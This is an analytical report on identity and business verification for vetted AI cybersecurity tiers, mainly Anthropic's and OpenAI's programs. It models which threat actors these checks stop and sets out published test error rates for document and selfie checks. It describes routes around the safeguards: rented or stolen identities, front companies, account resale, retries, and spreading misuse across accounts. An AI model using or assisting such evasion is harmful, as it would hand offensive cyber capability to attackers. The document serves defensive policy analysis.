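# Which threat actors identity verification for AI access screens out, and which it does not

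## What identity checks for restricted AI access establish, and who tries to pass them

AI developers increasingly offer their most capable models at more than one level of restriction. Anyone who opens an account gets the standard version, which has safeguards that block most requests useful for attacking computer systems. A vetted tier has fewer restrictions and is open only to approved users. Before approving an applicant, the developer carries out identity verification, which checks that the applicant is a particular real person, usually using an official photo document and a live selfie. For companies and institutes, it also carries out business verification, which checks that the organisation legally exists and that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs for cybersecurity work.

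AI providers check who the user is because they can infer little about the user's intent from the request alone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use". The capability that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it.

Suppose that a student, a ransomware crew and a foreign intelligence service each want a model that will write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw in software into unauthorised access. The developer asks each of them for a passport. The student can pass with his own, but his name will then be linked to everything he types, which may well deter him if he was only curious about the school's network. The crew's members don't want to reveal who they are, so they have to use a stolen identity or pay someone to appear on camera, which takes some money and effort. The intelligence service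 has the least difficulty because its government issues passports and it can send an employee or contractor with a real passport and a clean record.

A passport check alone therefore gives the developer no reliable reason to refuse any of them. Any other obstacles they face come from further checks and from effects of checking other than refusal.

### What each check proves

When an identity check works, a document and a selfie prove that a living person with a given name and face was in front of a camera on the day of enrolment. Tests and black-market prices offer evidence of how often forgeries get through. Even an authentic document does not establish whether the same person will use the account afterwards, or on whose behalf. OpenAI has tried to tie accounts more closely to their holders by requiring individuals who apply to its program to register a physical security key before starting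 identity verification. The key is a small device with a sign-in credential that nobody can copy to another device. It protects strongly against thieves who want an honest user's account, but much less against a holder who rents out his access, because he can mail the key to the renter.

Business registration proves that an official registry lists the organisation. A name, an address and a registration number reveal little about who controls the organisation or what it is really for. A front organisation passes this check because it is a legally real company or institute whose stated business hides its controller or its purpose. If the registration must also be a minimum age, an impostor has to wait or buy an existing company.

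When an applicant confirms an email address at the employer's domain, the developer learns that the applicant could read that mailbox when its message arrived. Someone who stole an employee's password or recently bought a plausible domain could do the same. The developer learns more by requiring an administrator to submit the application, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for organisations. This makes it harder for an employee to enrol the firm without its knowledge.

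Professional evidence, such as certificates, published research or credit for discovering a software flaw, proves skill, or at least past work under the applicant's name. It is the hardest evidence for an unskilled applicant to produce. But capable attackers also have the skill, and an expert at an intelligence contractor may have an excellent public record.

A reference from a client proves that someone will vouch for the applicant. Its value as evidence depends on how well the developer knows the client, because two front organisations can vouch for each other.

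Background checks can show that a person has no convictions or other adverse entries in the records the employer searched. They miss offenders who have not been caught and employees who become malicious after the check. The evidence is weaker still in Anthropic's program, which relies on the organisation's own attestation that it has background checks in place.

Unlike the other checks, government review may draw on intelligence that no company has, such as which institutes work for a foreign military. It probably has the best chance of stopping a rival state's program. It is less useful against programs the reviewing government doesn't know about, and it is poorly suited to judging that government's own contractors.

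None of these checks shows what an applicant intends. At most, developers ask applicants what they plan to do and have them sign the answer. In OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese edition of the application form for organisations, the applicant warrants that its answers are true and accepts that a false one is a material breach of contract. This gives OpenAI grounds to cut off an applicant if it discovers the lie by other means. OpenAI also acknowledges on the form that it expects these measures to reduce the risk of misuse in combination with its other cyber safeguards, not to prevent all misuse.

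### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They belonged to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that secure critical software. Alongside it, the Cyber Verification Program gave approved applicants a single level of reduced safeguards on other Claude models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two into one program with three tiers. This made access to the strongest models depend much more on an application process, and so on what its checks can establish.

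The rules below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December 2026. A red team is a group that attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses, and penetration testing is the same work done as a defined job.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure |
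| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand | None |

For Defense Access, an individual needs a physical government-issued photo ID, a phone in case a selfie is required, and a description of their security work. An organisation also gives its registration details and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces access keys at least every seven days. Neither has to submit a certificate or other proof of past work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the individual researchers who may qualify as people with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, so reviewers may still look for such a record.

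Red Team Access requires much more, and the requirements depend on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs one of these in its own name: a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; authority to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; or a testing accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these must have a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's in-house team must document the company's security program, for example with an ISO 27001 certificate, and give the name of its lead and its approximate headcount. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test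 in advance, and show certificates, public work or a redacted report. Government red teams must provide the same evidence, except for proof of a security program.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This should stop most applicants who invent their careers, but it is less effective against threat actors whose careers are real. A CVE credit, for example, is evidence that an applicant firm can find flaws, but it is little evidence of what the firm does with the flaws it doesn't disclose.

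Anthropic and the US government jointly review in depth every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they are allowed to test such systems and explain which activities Red Team Access does not allow. Existing members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used.

An organisation can prove its identity and still be refused access. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed several possible reasons: a main business outside defensive work, a legal environment in which someone could compel access, a risk that capabilities might leak to others, or a customer base made up primarily of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. These criteria bear on state programs more directly than any identity document does. Anthropic had removed the list by early December, so it is unclear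 how far reviewers still follow it.

Some activity remains off limits in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline by flooding it), physical-world damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last restriction depends on users stating their intent, which few serious attackers will do.

The rules also let people gain access without applying themselves. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies on its behalf. After approval, an administrator can add colleagues without a new application, although in the two upper tiers those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application. On Team plans, Defense Access extends to every user automatically. A rejected applicant may try again after seven days.

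How much a successful applicant gains depends heavily on the access tier. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the ten multistage cyber operations in CyScenarioBench, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that when the user had no approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

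The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic keeps its research biology safeguards in force in all three tiers, so a laboratory with Specialized Access faces the same biological restrictions as it did before approval.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, began earlier in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described access by model: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) instead introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for exploit development, penetration testing and similar tasks. Daybreak Red includes models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity.

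Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, replace their passwords with stronger sign-in methods, register the hardware key and then pass identity verification. OpenAI says that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. The program is closed to applicants in some regions.

Organisations apply once, through an administrator, and describe their cybersecurity capabilities and planned work. The person who submits the form shows a government identity document and gives basic information about the business. OpenAI asks for stronger verification for Red than for Blue, but describes its decision in general terms. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. Anthropic's itemised list for Red Team Access is easier for outsiders to assess, but also easier for impostors to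 prepare for. OpenAI's vaguer policy may therefore offer some protection, but honest applicants cannot tell what is missing from their applications.

Governments have a separate route with extra terms. They may use the models for authorised defensive work but not for offensive operations, and their contractors may take part only to support the approved mission.

The newest addition, on 5 November, was OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Approval for Red does not cover this model, which requires a further approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is starting with a small number of customers. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but OpenAI requires Red for reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

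OpenAI has also compared compliance across its access tiers. In August, it compiled requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits and bypassing authentication, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

Both sets of results come from the developers' own tests, and OpenAI chose its test requests to show what Red adds. Blue and Defense Access also unlock work that can serve an attacker, such as malware analysis. Even so, both companies' figures show the same pattern. In the lower tier, which individuals can enter by passing an identity check, the models still refuse most openly offensive work. They do much more of it in the tiers that only organisations can enter, so a misuser who wants working exploits has to get past the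 checks on organisations or find someone who already has.

Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its process, after which it removed access from the individual Blue accounts involved and invited their holders to reapply. It has not said how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused one. Applicants who fail can try again if the verification software allows it, but OpenAI's support staff will not override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

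Both developers also let approved firms use the models on behalf of customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access and can steer the model, and much lower when a customer receives only a finished patch or an alert. In an approved "managed service", the firm's staff therefore operate Claude and the customer never prompts it. OpenAI has a partner program for the same purpose, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners using the models in security products, managed services and customer engagements. In these arrangements, the partner takes on much of the work of vetting customers.

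### Who applies

Would-be misusers differ mainly in what they can spend, how long they will wait, whose identities they can present, and what happens to them if someone finds out. The six classes below are working definitions, and real groups will fit more than one.

| Class | Money | Patience | Access to real identities | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | Little | Minutes or hours | His own, perhaps a friend's | High once he gives his name |
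| Low-resource criminal | Modest sums | Days or weeks | A few stolen or rented ones | Moderate; varies by country |
| Organised crime group | Substantial | Months | A steady supply, stolen or rented | Low for leaders beyond the reach of police, higher for people they hire |
| Well-funded group | Enough to own companies and pay qualified staff | Years | Genuine staff and genuine companies | Ranges from prison to almost none |
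| State program | Ample for this purpose | Years | Genuine documents, institutes and contractors | Very low at home; some diplomatic cost |
| Insider | None needed | None needed | His own, already approved | High: a known name, a job and a contract |

A casual misuser, such as the student in the opening example, has little money, skill or persistence and misuses a model if doing so is easy and anonymous. A low-resource criminal will pay for stolen or rented access but cannot keep up a false organisation. An organised crime group can keep one up, at least for a while, because it is a lasting enterprise with a division of labour. A ransomware crew may belong to either class, depending on its size and age. Well-funded groups are non-state bodies such as violent sects and commercial spyware firms. Their exposure varies widely because a sect planning murder breaks the law everywhere, while a spyware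 firm may trade legally in its home country. A state program is an intelligence, military or weapons effort that a government runs or pays for, including its contractors and institutes.

An insider is an approved user, or an employee or contractor of an approved organisation, who misuses access or passes it on. Insiders are defined by their position, and any of the other classes of actor may try to bribe or recruit one. Some misusers skip the application and buy access from an account reseller, a service that sells the use of accounts or keys registered to someone else.

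### Refusal, deterrence and traceability

Checks affect these people in three ways. The developer may refuse an applicant, the prospect of the check may deter someone from applying, and an applicant who passes leaves a name that can be used to trace misuse to them later. A check that produces hardly any refusals may still be useful because it deters people or makes misuse traceable.

Refusal stops applicants who lack something the developer requires. A lone criminal with a rented passport cannot apply for Red Team Access, and if he invents a small testing firm, he also needs two certified testers and a year-old registration. Applicants with enough money and time can get most of these things, so refusal becomes less effective as their resources increase, from casual misusers to state programs, at least until a government joins the review.

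Deterrence probably accounts for most of the effect of identity checks on casual misusers. It is also the hardest part to measure, because a developer has no record of why people closed the page. If few applicants are refused, it may be because few misusers are interested, because the check deterred them, or because they are passing it. Checks can also deter honest people, such as independent researchers who do not want to hand over a passport or buy a hardware key, and nobody counts these people either.

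Traceability has more conditions. The name on file must belong to the person responsible, the developer must have a record of what the account did, and some authority must be willing to act on it. These conditions are all likely to hold for the student. If the ransomware crew rented an identity, the trail may end with the person who took the selfie. An intelligence officer using his own name may be easy to identify but face no prosecution at home, though the developer can close the account and publish what it found. As for records, Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include a retention exemption.

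Identity checks don't screen out insiders, because their credentials are genuine and they may have had no bad intentions when they applied. But an insider who misuses his own account is the easiest kind of misuser to trace, because the developer has his verified name or can get it from his employer, and he has a career to lose. Identity checks therefore work against insiders almost entirely by making them aware that the developer can find them, and do little to deter those who believe that nobody reads the logs.

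## A model of who applies, who passes and how much harm is avoided

Refusal, deterrence and traceability all feed into one decision: whether a would-be misuser thinks an application is worth making. If he weighs his likely gains against his likely losses, he applies when

p × V > C + q × D

where p is his chance of passing, V is what access is worth to him, C is what the attempt costs him in money and effort, q is the chance that someone traces the application or the later misuse to him, and D is what he loses if that happens. Stricter checks lower p or raise C, and better records raise q. Developers have little influence over D, which depends mostly on where the applicant lives, what job he has and whose laws he must obey.

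All values below are illustrative. Developers publish almost none of the real values, but the arithmetic still shows which quantities matter most.

### How the loss from being traced varies

A student who is curious about his school's network has perhaps a 90% chance of passing with his own passport. Suppose access is worth $100 to him, applying takes $10 worth of his time, and he would lose $50,000 in future earnings if the school traced an attack to him. His expected gain is $90, or $80 after subtracting his time. A one-in-500 chance of being traced adds an expected loss of $100, which is enough to deter him from applying.

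D is large for the student, and for any resident with a career, because a school, an employer or a court can punish them. It is close to zero for an intelligence officer abroad, whose own government ordered him to apply. His decision depends almost entirely on whether p × V exceeds C, and C is small for someone who already has genuine documents.

A ransomware crew can bring its D close to zero by applying in another person's name, since the trail then leads to that person. This raises C, because the crew has to buy or rent the identity (the next section gives real prices), and usually lowers p. But if access is worth $100,000 to the crew and each attempt costs $1,000, a 2% chance of passing is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

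An insider has already passed verification and needs no more money or effort to get access. For him the rule reduces to V > q × D, and the developer can influence only q.

The formula gives equal weight to doubling the chance of being traced and doubling the loss, but people probably don't. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a paper on AI behaviour that draws on criminology, cites Nagin (2013) for the finding that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. If this holds for AI misuse, developers would gain more from convincing users that someone reads the logs than from threatening heavier penalties.

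V also changes with the tier. Because OpenAI's models still refuse most advanced attack requests under Blue access, a serious attacker has little reason to apply for Blue and a strong reason to apply for Red. The mix of applicants is likely to get worse as access becomes more valuable. A burden that deters criminals from applying for the lower tier may be too small to deter them from applying for the higher one.

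### When a check can separate the two types

A requirement can sort people who otherwise look alike if meeting it costs some of them more than others. In a 1973 paper, Michael Spence considered employers who cannot observe which workers are productive. In his simplest example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive one is worth 1. Education does not make either more productive, but an amount y costs the less productive worker y and the productive worker y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker will not get y* if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The productive worker will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, but no requirement would do so if education cost both types the same.

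Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz applied related reasoning to insurance in 1976. An insurer that cannot identify risky customers can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. Customers who rarely make claims accept the partial cover and risky ones pay for the full cover, so customers sort themselves by risk. The insurer sets the terms without knowing each customer's risk, much as AI developers set terms for applicants when they publish tiers and entry requirements. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes such a menu for AI in general: anonymous use of deliberately limited models, registration for stronger ones, and full identification and logging for vetted organisations that use the most capable.

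A check separates legitimate applicants from malicious ones only if the burden of passing it exceeds the value of access for malicious applicants but not for legitimate ones. A passport check can meet this condition even though everyone hands over the same kind of document, because an honest security analyst loses little by giving her name, whereas the student takes on the expected loss q × D. A requirement for a published vulnerability credit relies instead on a difference in effort. An established testing firm already has a credit, but an impostor may need months of skilled work to earn one.

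A state program finds the general requirements no harder to meet than an honest applicant does, or finds them easier. Its contractor may already have the credit, the certificates and a registration that is several years old. An honest researcher working alone may have none of these, and access is probably worth far less to her than to an intelligence service. If the developer keeps raising its general requirements, she will drop out long before the contractor does. The developer can tell the two apart only with information that the contractor cannot buy or earn, such as a government's intelligence about who controls the contractor.

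### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 9,000 are legitimate, 950 are casual misusers, 45 belong to organised crime groups and 5 work for state programs. For simplicity, the example leaves out the other classes. The pass rate is the share of each class that is approved, so an applicant who quits when asked for a passport counts as not passing. This is why the rate for casual misusers can be as low as 2% even though many of them own a valid passport.

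The harm weight is the expected harm from one approved applicant, relative to that from a casual misuser. Harm without a check is the number of applicants times the weight, and harm after the check is the number approved times the weight.

| Class | Applicants | Pass rate | Approved | Harm weight | Harm without a check | Harm after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,000 | 90% | 8,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
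| Casual | 950 | 2% | 19 | 1 | 950 | 19 |
| Organised | 45 | 50% | 22.5 | 20 | 900 | 450 |
| State | 5 | 80% | 4 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 8,145.5 | | 2,350 | 869 |

The check reduces the number of malicious people by about 95%, from 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants (10%) to 45.5 of the 8,145.5 approved users (about 0.6%). Expected harm falls by only about 63%, from 2,350 to 869, because the check removes mostly the people who would have done the least damage.

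The result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weights for casual, organised and state | Harm without a check | Harm after the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 950 + 45 + 5 = 1,000 | 19 + 22.5 + 4 = 45.5 | 95% |
| 1, 20, 100 | 950 + 900 + 500 = 2,350 | 19 + 450 + 400 = 869 | 63% |
| 1, 20, 1,000 | 950 + 900 + 5,000 = 6,850 | 19 + 450 + 4,000 = 4,469 | 35% |

The same check, with the same applicants and decisions, therefore avoids between about a third and nearly all of the harm. The share of harm that remains is the average of the three pass rates, weighted by the harm each class would do without a check. As the state weight grows, this average moves towards the state pass rate of 80%, so the reduction in harm moves towards 20%.

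With weights of 1, 20 and 100, stopping every remaining casual misuser would remove 19 of the 869 units of harm. Halving the pass rate of organised crime groups would remove 225, and halving that of state programs would remove 200. A developer that has already deterred most casual misusers would therefore gain little from a better selfie check that mainly catches more of them, and could gain much more from stricter checks on organisations.

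*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare ways of releasing a model. For each type of attack, it multiplies attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. It then scales the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the model is released, which is 1 for a public interface and lower for restricted access. In the worked example, this factor would be 0.37 with the middle set of weights (869 ÷ 2,350) and 0.65 with the highest state weight. The paper's own values are also illustrative. Anterola, Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as weakest on how well release conditions work, which is what a developer designing a vetted tier most needs to know.

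### Repeated attempts and shared accounts

An applicant whom the developer rejects can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so a check that stops nine out of ten attempts would let through about two-thirds of applicants who try ten times.

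Such applicants also have reason to keep trying. If nobody can trace the attempts to the ransomware crew and one failure doesn't affect the next attempt, a second attempt is as worthwhile as the first. At a 10% chance of success, the crew needs ten attempts on average, which at $1,000 each cost $10,000 for access worth $100,000. With Anthropic's seven-day wait after each rejection, ten applications under one name would take at least nine weeks. The student would lose interest in that time, but the crew can probably wait.

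The formula is accurate only if attempts are independent. It fits best when rejections come from chance, such as a blurred photo or a hurried reviewer, or when the applicant uses a new identity each time. It overstates the chance of eventually passing when the cause of rejection persists. Suppose that the average pass rate is 10% because one applicant in ten has the required certificate and the other nine do not. The nine will fail all ten attempts, so the overall pass rate stays at 10%. A developer that recognises a rejected face or document also makes later attempts harder. The formula understates applicants' chances if they learn from each failure, though OpenAI's refusal to explain its decisions presumably slows this learning.

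The pass rates in the worked example already include repeated attempts. If they covered only a first attempt, and everyone who failed made one more independent attempt, the reduction in malicious headcount would fall from 95% to 92%. With weights of 1, 20 and 100, the reduction in harm would fall from 63% to 49%. Retrying helps most when the chance of passing is already substantial, as it is for the more dangerous classes in this example.

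Attackers may also apply again because the developer has banned them after approval. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a determined adversary can spread its activity over several accounts so that no single one looks suspicious. Each new account takes some effort to open, and stronger identity or payment checks increase that effort. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to measure it in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. One group of hired testers tries to get round the model's safeguards, but keeps its accounts when it breaks the rules. A separate group measures how long it takes to evade the identity checks and open a replacement account. The developer adds this time for every ban the first group would have received, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the testers could not use.

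Clymer and colleagues then estimate how many misusers would persist for that long. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the damage from a success and by the chance of success, which they average over how much time different people will invest. They consider only novices with less than $30,000 and call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method suits casual misusers and low-resource criminals, for whom extra hours are an obstacle. It is much less informative about an organisation that can assign staff to open accounts all day.

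All these calculations treat each account as having one user. Suppose that one of the organised groups approved in the worked example resells access to 500 of the casual misusers whom the check had kept out. The developer's records still show 45.5 malicious approvals, but about 545 malicious people now have access. The check then reduces the number of malicious users by 45% instead of 95%, and harm by 42% instead of 63%. The group could also sell to people who never applied, so the number of malicious people with access could exceed the original 1,000 malicious applicants.

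Sharing can also happen within the rules, since one approval for Red Team Access can cover 75 people. Theft adds more users, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, warns that the defenders who get the most advanced capabilities will become valuable targets. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes penalties for users who let unauthorised people into a registered account. Such penalties raise D for an honest firm with a careless employee but hardly affect a reseller who opened the account in someone else's name.

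### What published proposals expect of well-resourced applicants

Much of the research on customer checks for AI borrows from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients and the real owners of client companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted the US government to impose similar duties on cloud companies that rent out enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They expected evasion, since a customer could divide a large project into parts that each fall below the reporting threshold, pose as several customers, or hide behind a shell company with no real business of its own. In banking, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 sharply increased reports to the authorities, but also led customers to behave more evasively. Egan and Heim thought that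 rules on disclosing company owners could help, but that malicious actors would still hide their identities because advanced AI is so valuable. They suggested that a government team carry out its own investigations and spot checks.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) takes a similar view. It considers identity checks on large computing customers feasible but says customers can falsify much of the information cloud companies collect. A provider may need the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients to identify a well-resourced actor who is hiding its identity, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. Such checks are practical when there are few customers and each spends millions. Among the vetted tiers, only those with few applicants and long reviews, such as Anthropic's Specialized Access, come close to these conditions, since a two-day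 review of an individual is too short for an intelligence report.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, is more optimistic. He describes a system that refuses sensitive requests by default and opens each category of knowledge to users with the right credentials. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge requires no credentials, laboratory protocols of moderate risk require an identity check, and high-risk details require a biosafety certificate. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user and sees its main uses as deterrence and an audit trail. He argues that developers can make the requirements strict enough to deter the "overwhelming majority of adversaries". This is plausible as a claim about the number of adversaries, and the worked example also excludes most of them. But the 5% of malicious applicants who remain in that example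 account for 37% of the original harm with the middle weights, and 65% with the highest state weight.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and claims that customer checks ensure that computing providers block or flag high-risk actors. These checks include comparing customers' names with sanctions lists and other watchlists. They can catch a sanctioned company that applies under its own name, but the company can hide its name by applying through a front organisation. The history that Egan and Heim describe gives little reason to expect AI companies to be better than banks at detecting these fronts.

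Recent work on related problems is more cautious about the most capable applicants. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking that a customer's line of business matches its declared use of computing power. It acknowledges that shell companies can get round this check, and treats it as one layer of enforcement, not the main safeguard against the most determined adversaries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that ordinary background and identity checks on job applicants at technology companies may not stop highly capable state-aligned actors. A developer that relies on documents and a selfie is in a weaker position than an employer, which usually interviews applicants and then sees their work every day.

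### Unknown weights, other models and lost defenders

The harm weights are the least certain numbers in the worked example, and they affect the result most. Each weight depends on both how much damage an actor is able and willing to do and its uplift, meaning how much more harm it can do with the model than with what it already has. One may be high when the other is low. A state program can do enormous damage, but the model may add little if the program already has skilled attackers and good tools, while it may add a lot for a lone criminal who starts with very little. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found no uniform pattern across nine risk models in whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more, so a state weight of 100 could be much too high or much too low.

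The example also assumes that misusers who fail the check do no AI-assisted harm, but they may use another model. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that access restrictions cannot fully stop adversaries from using open models that are slightly behind the best, stealing advanced ones or building their own. If those who fail the check can do half as much harm with another model, the reduction in the middle case falls from 63% to about 32%. It may fall less for casual misusers, some of whom will give up at the first obstacle, and more for groups that know where to find other models. The reduction will also shrink over time if freely available models catch up with the restricted one.

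Substitutes can also make a developer's own records misleading. In the decision rule, V is the value of access beyond the best alternative. When a good open model appears, V falls and fewer malicious people apply. The developer then sees fewer suspicious applications and may conclude that its check has become more effective, although the same people are causing harm with the open model.

The check in the worked example keeps out 900 legitimate applicants, almost as many as the roughly 955 malicious ones. If requiring more documents cut the legitimate pass rate from 90% to 70% and had no effect on anyone else, another 1,800 legitimate applicants would lose access. The malicious share of approved users would rise from about 0.6% to 0.7%, even though no more malicious applicants got in. A developer that judges its program by this share would wrongly conclude that the check had become worse at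 keeping out malicious applicants.

These losses matter for security because many legitimate applicants prevent harm. With the middle weights, the check avoids 1,481 units of harm and shuts out 900 legitimate users, or about 1.6 units avoided per user excluded. If those users would have prevented more than that on average with the model, the check would do more harm than good. Someone who finds flaws in widely used software could easily prevent that much, though a hobbyist probably could not, and many of those excluded could still do useful work with the standard version.

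Wybitul considers the burden on legitimate users acceptable in pathogen biology. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries to a model. But while most users would never notice the system, a virologist might encounter it every day and, as Wybitul recognises, could lose access altogether if her country does not issue the required certificate. Egan and Heim warn that if one country alone imposes checks on cloud customers, those who place a high value on privacy may move to providers elsewhere. Some of those customers will be honest, and once they leave, the country can no longer see what any of them are doing.

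## Tests and black-market prices of checks on individuals

The worked example's pass rates and the ransomware crew's $1,000 per attempt were assumptions. For checks on individuals, however, US government trials have measured how often identity software makes mistakes, and researchers have recorded what criminals charge for ready-made identities and accounts.

An online identity check usually has three parts. The document check tests whether a photographed passport or driving licence is genuine. The face match compares a selfie with the photo on the document. The liveness check looks for signs that the selfie shows a living person rather than a printout, a mask or a screen. Each part can accept an impostor or reject an honest applicant. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry specification, defines the document false accept rate as the share of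 checks on fake documents that confirm them as genuine. A rate of 10% means that one fake in ten gets through, not that one approved user in ten used a fake document.

An impostor rarely has to fool all three parts:

| What the applicant uses | Document check | Face match | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged document with his own photo | Must fool it | Passes | Passes |
| Another person's genuine document and his own face | Passes | Must fool it | Passes |
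| Another person's genuine document and an imitation of that person's face | Passes | Passes if the likeness is good | Must fool it |
| A paid helper with the helper's own document | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An account that someone else has already verified | Never faces it | Never faces it | Never faces it |

Error rates are informative about the top three rows only.

### Document checks

The best recent evidence comes from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, a trial of vendors' software at the Maryland Test Facility. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran it with the Transportation Security Administration and the standards agency NIST, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. DHS withheld the vendors' names from the results, though several have since identified themselves.

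The document test covered seven systems, and DHS investigators' laboratory helped supply the fakes. Accounts of the sample differ. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* mentions documents from Maryland and California, while *Separating Signal from Noise*, by Microblink, one of the vendors tested, describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states.

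Five of the seven systems accepted more fakes than DHS's minimum standard allows, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met the standard on both counts. That system was probably Microblink's, since the company's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* claims that no other vendor kept all its error rates below 10%. Microblink reports that its system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents.

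The other results were much worse. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents (0.6%) accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a forger was more likely to pass than an honest applicant. A developer therefore cannot assume that a system is secure because it rejects many people.

Repeated attempts widen the gap between vendors. By the earlier formula, which assumes independent attempts, a forger who tried ten times would have about an 8% chance of passing Microblink's system at least once, and about a 77% chance with the system that accepted 13.8% of forgeries.

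An earlier DHS trial tested 12 document systems on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake cards. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that performance varied with the state that issued the card and the phone used to photograph it. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that DHS did not publish the error rates, to avoid helping fraudsters, but that an official called them "quite large". Neither trial tested foreign documents. Since performance varied between American states, it may vary more across the passports and identity cards of the many countries where AI developers have users.

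### Face matching and liveness

Software is much better at comparing faces than at spotting forged documents. DHS tested 16 face-matching systems with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Ten met its minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Paravision, the vendor with the fewest false matches, reported 26 in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000.

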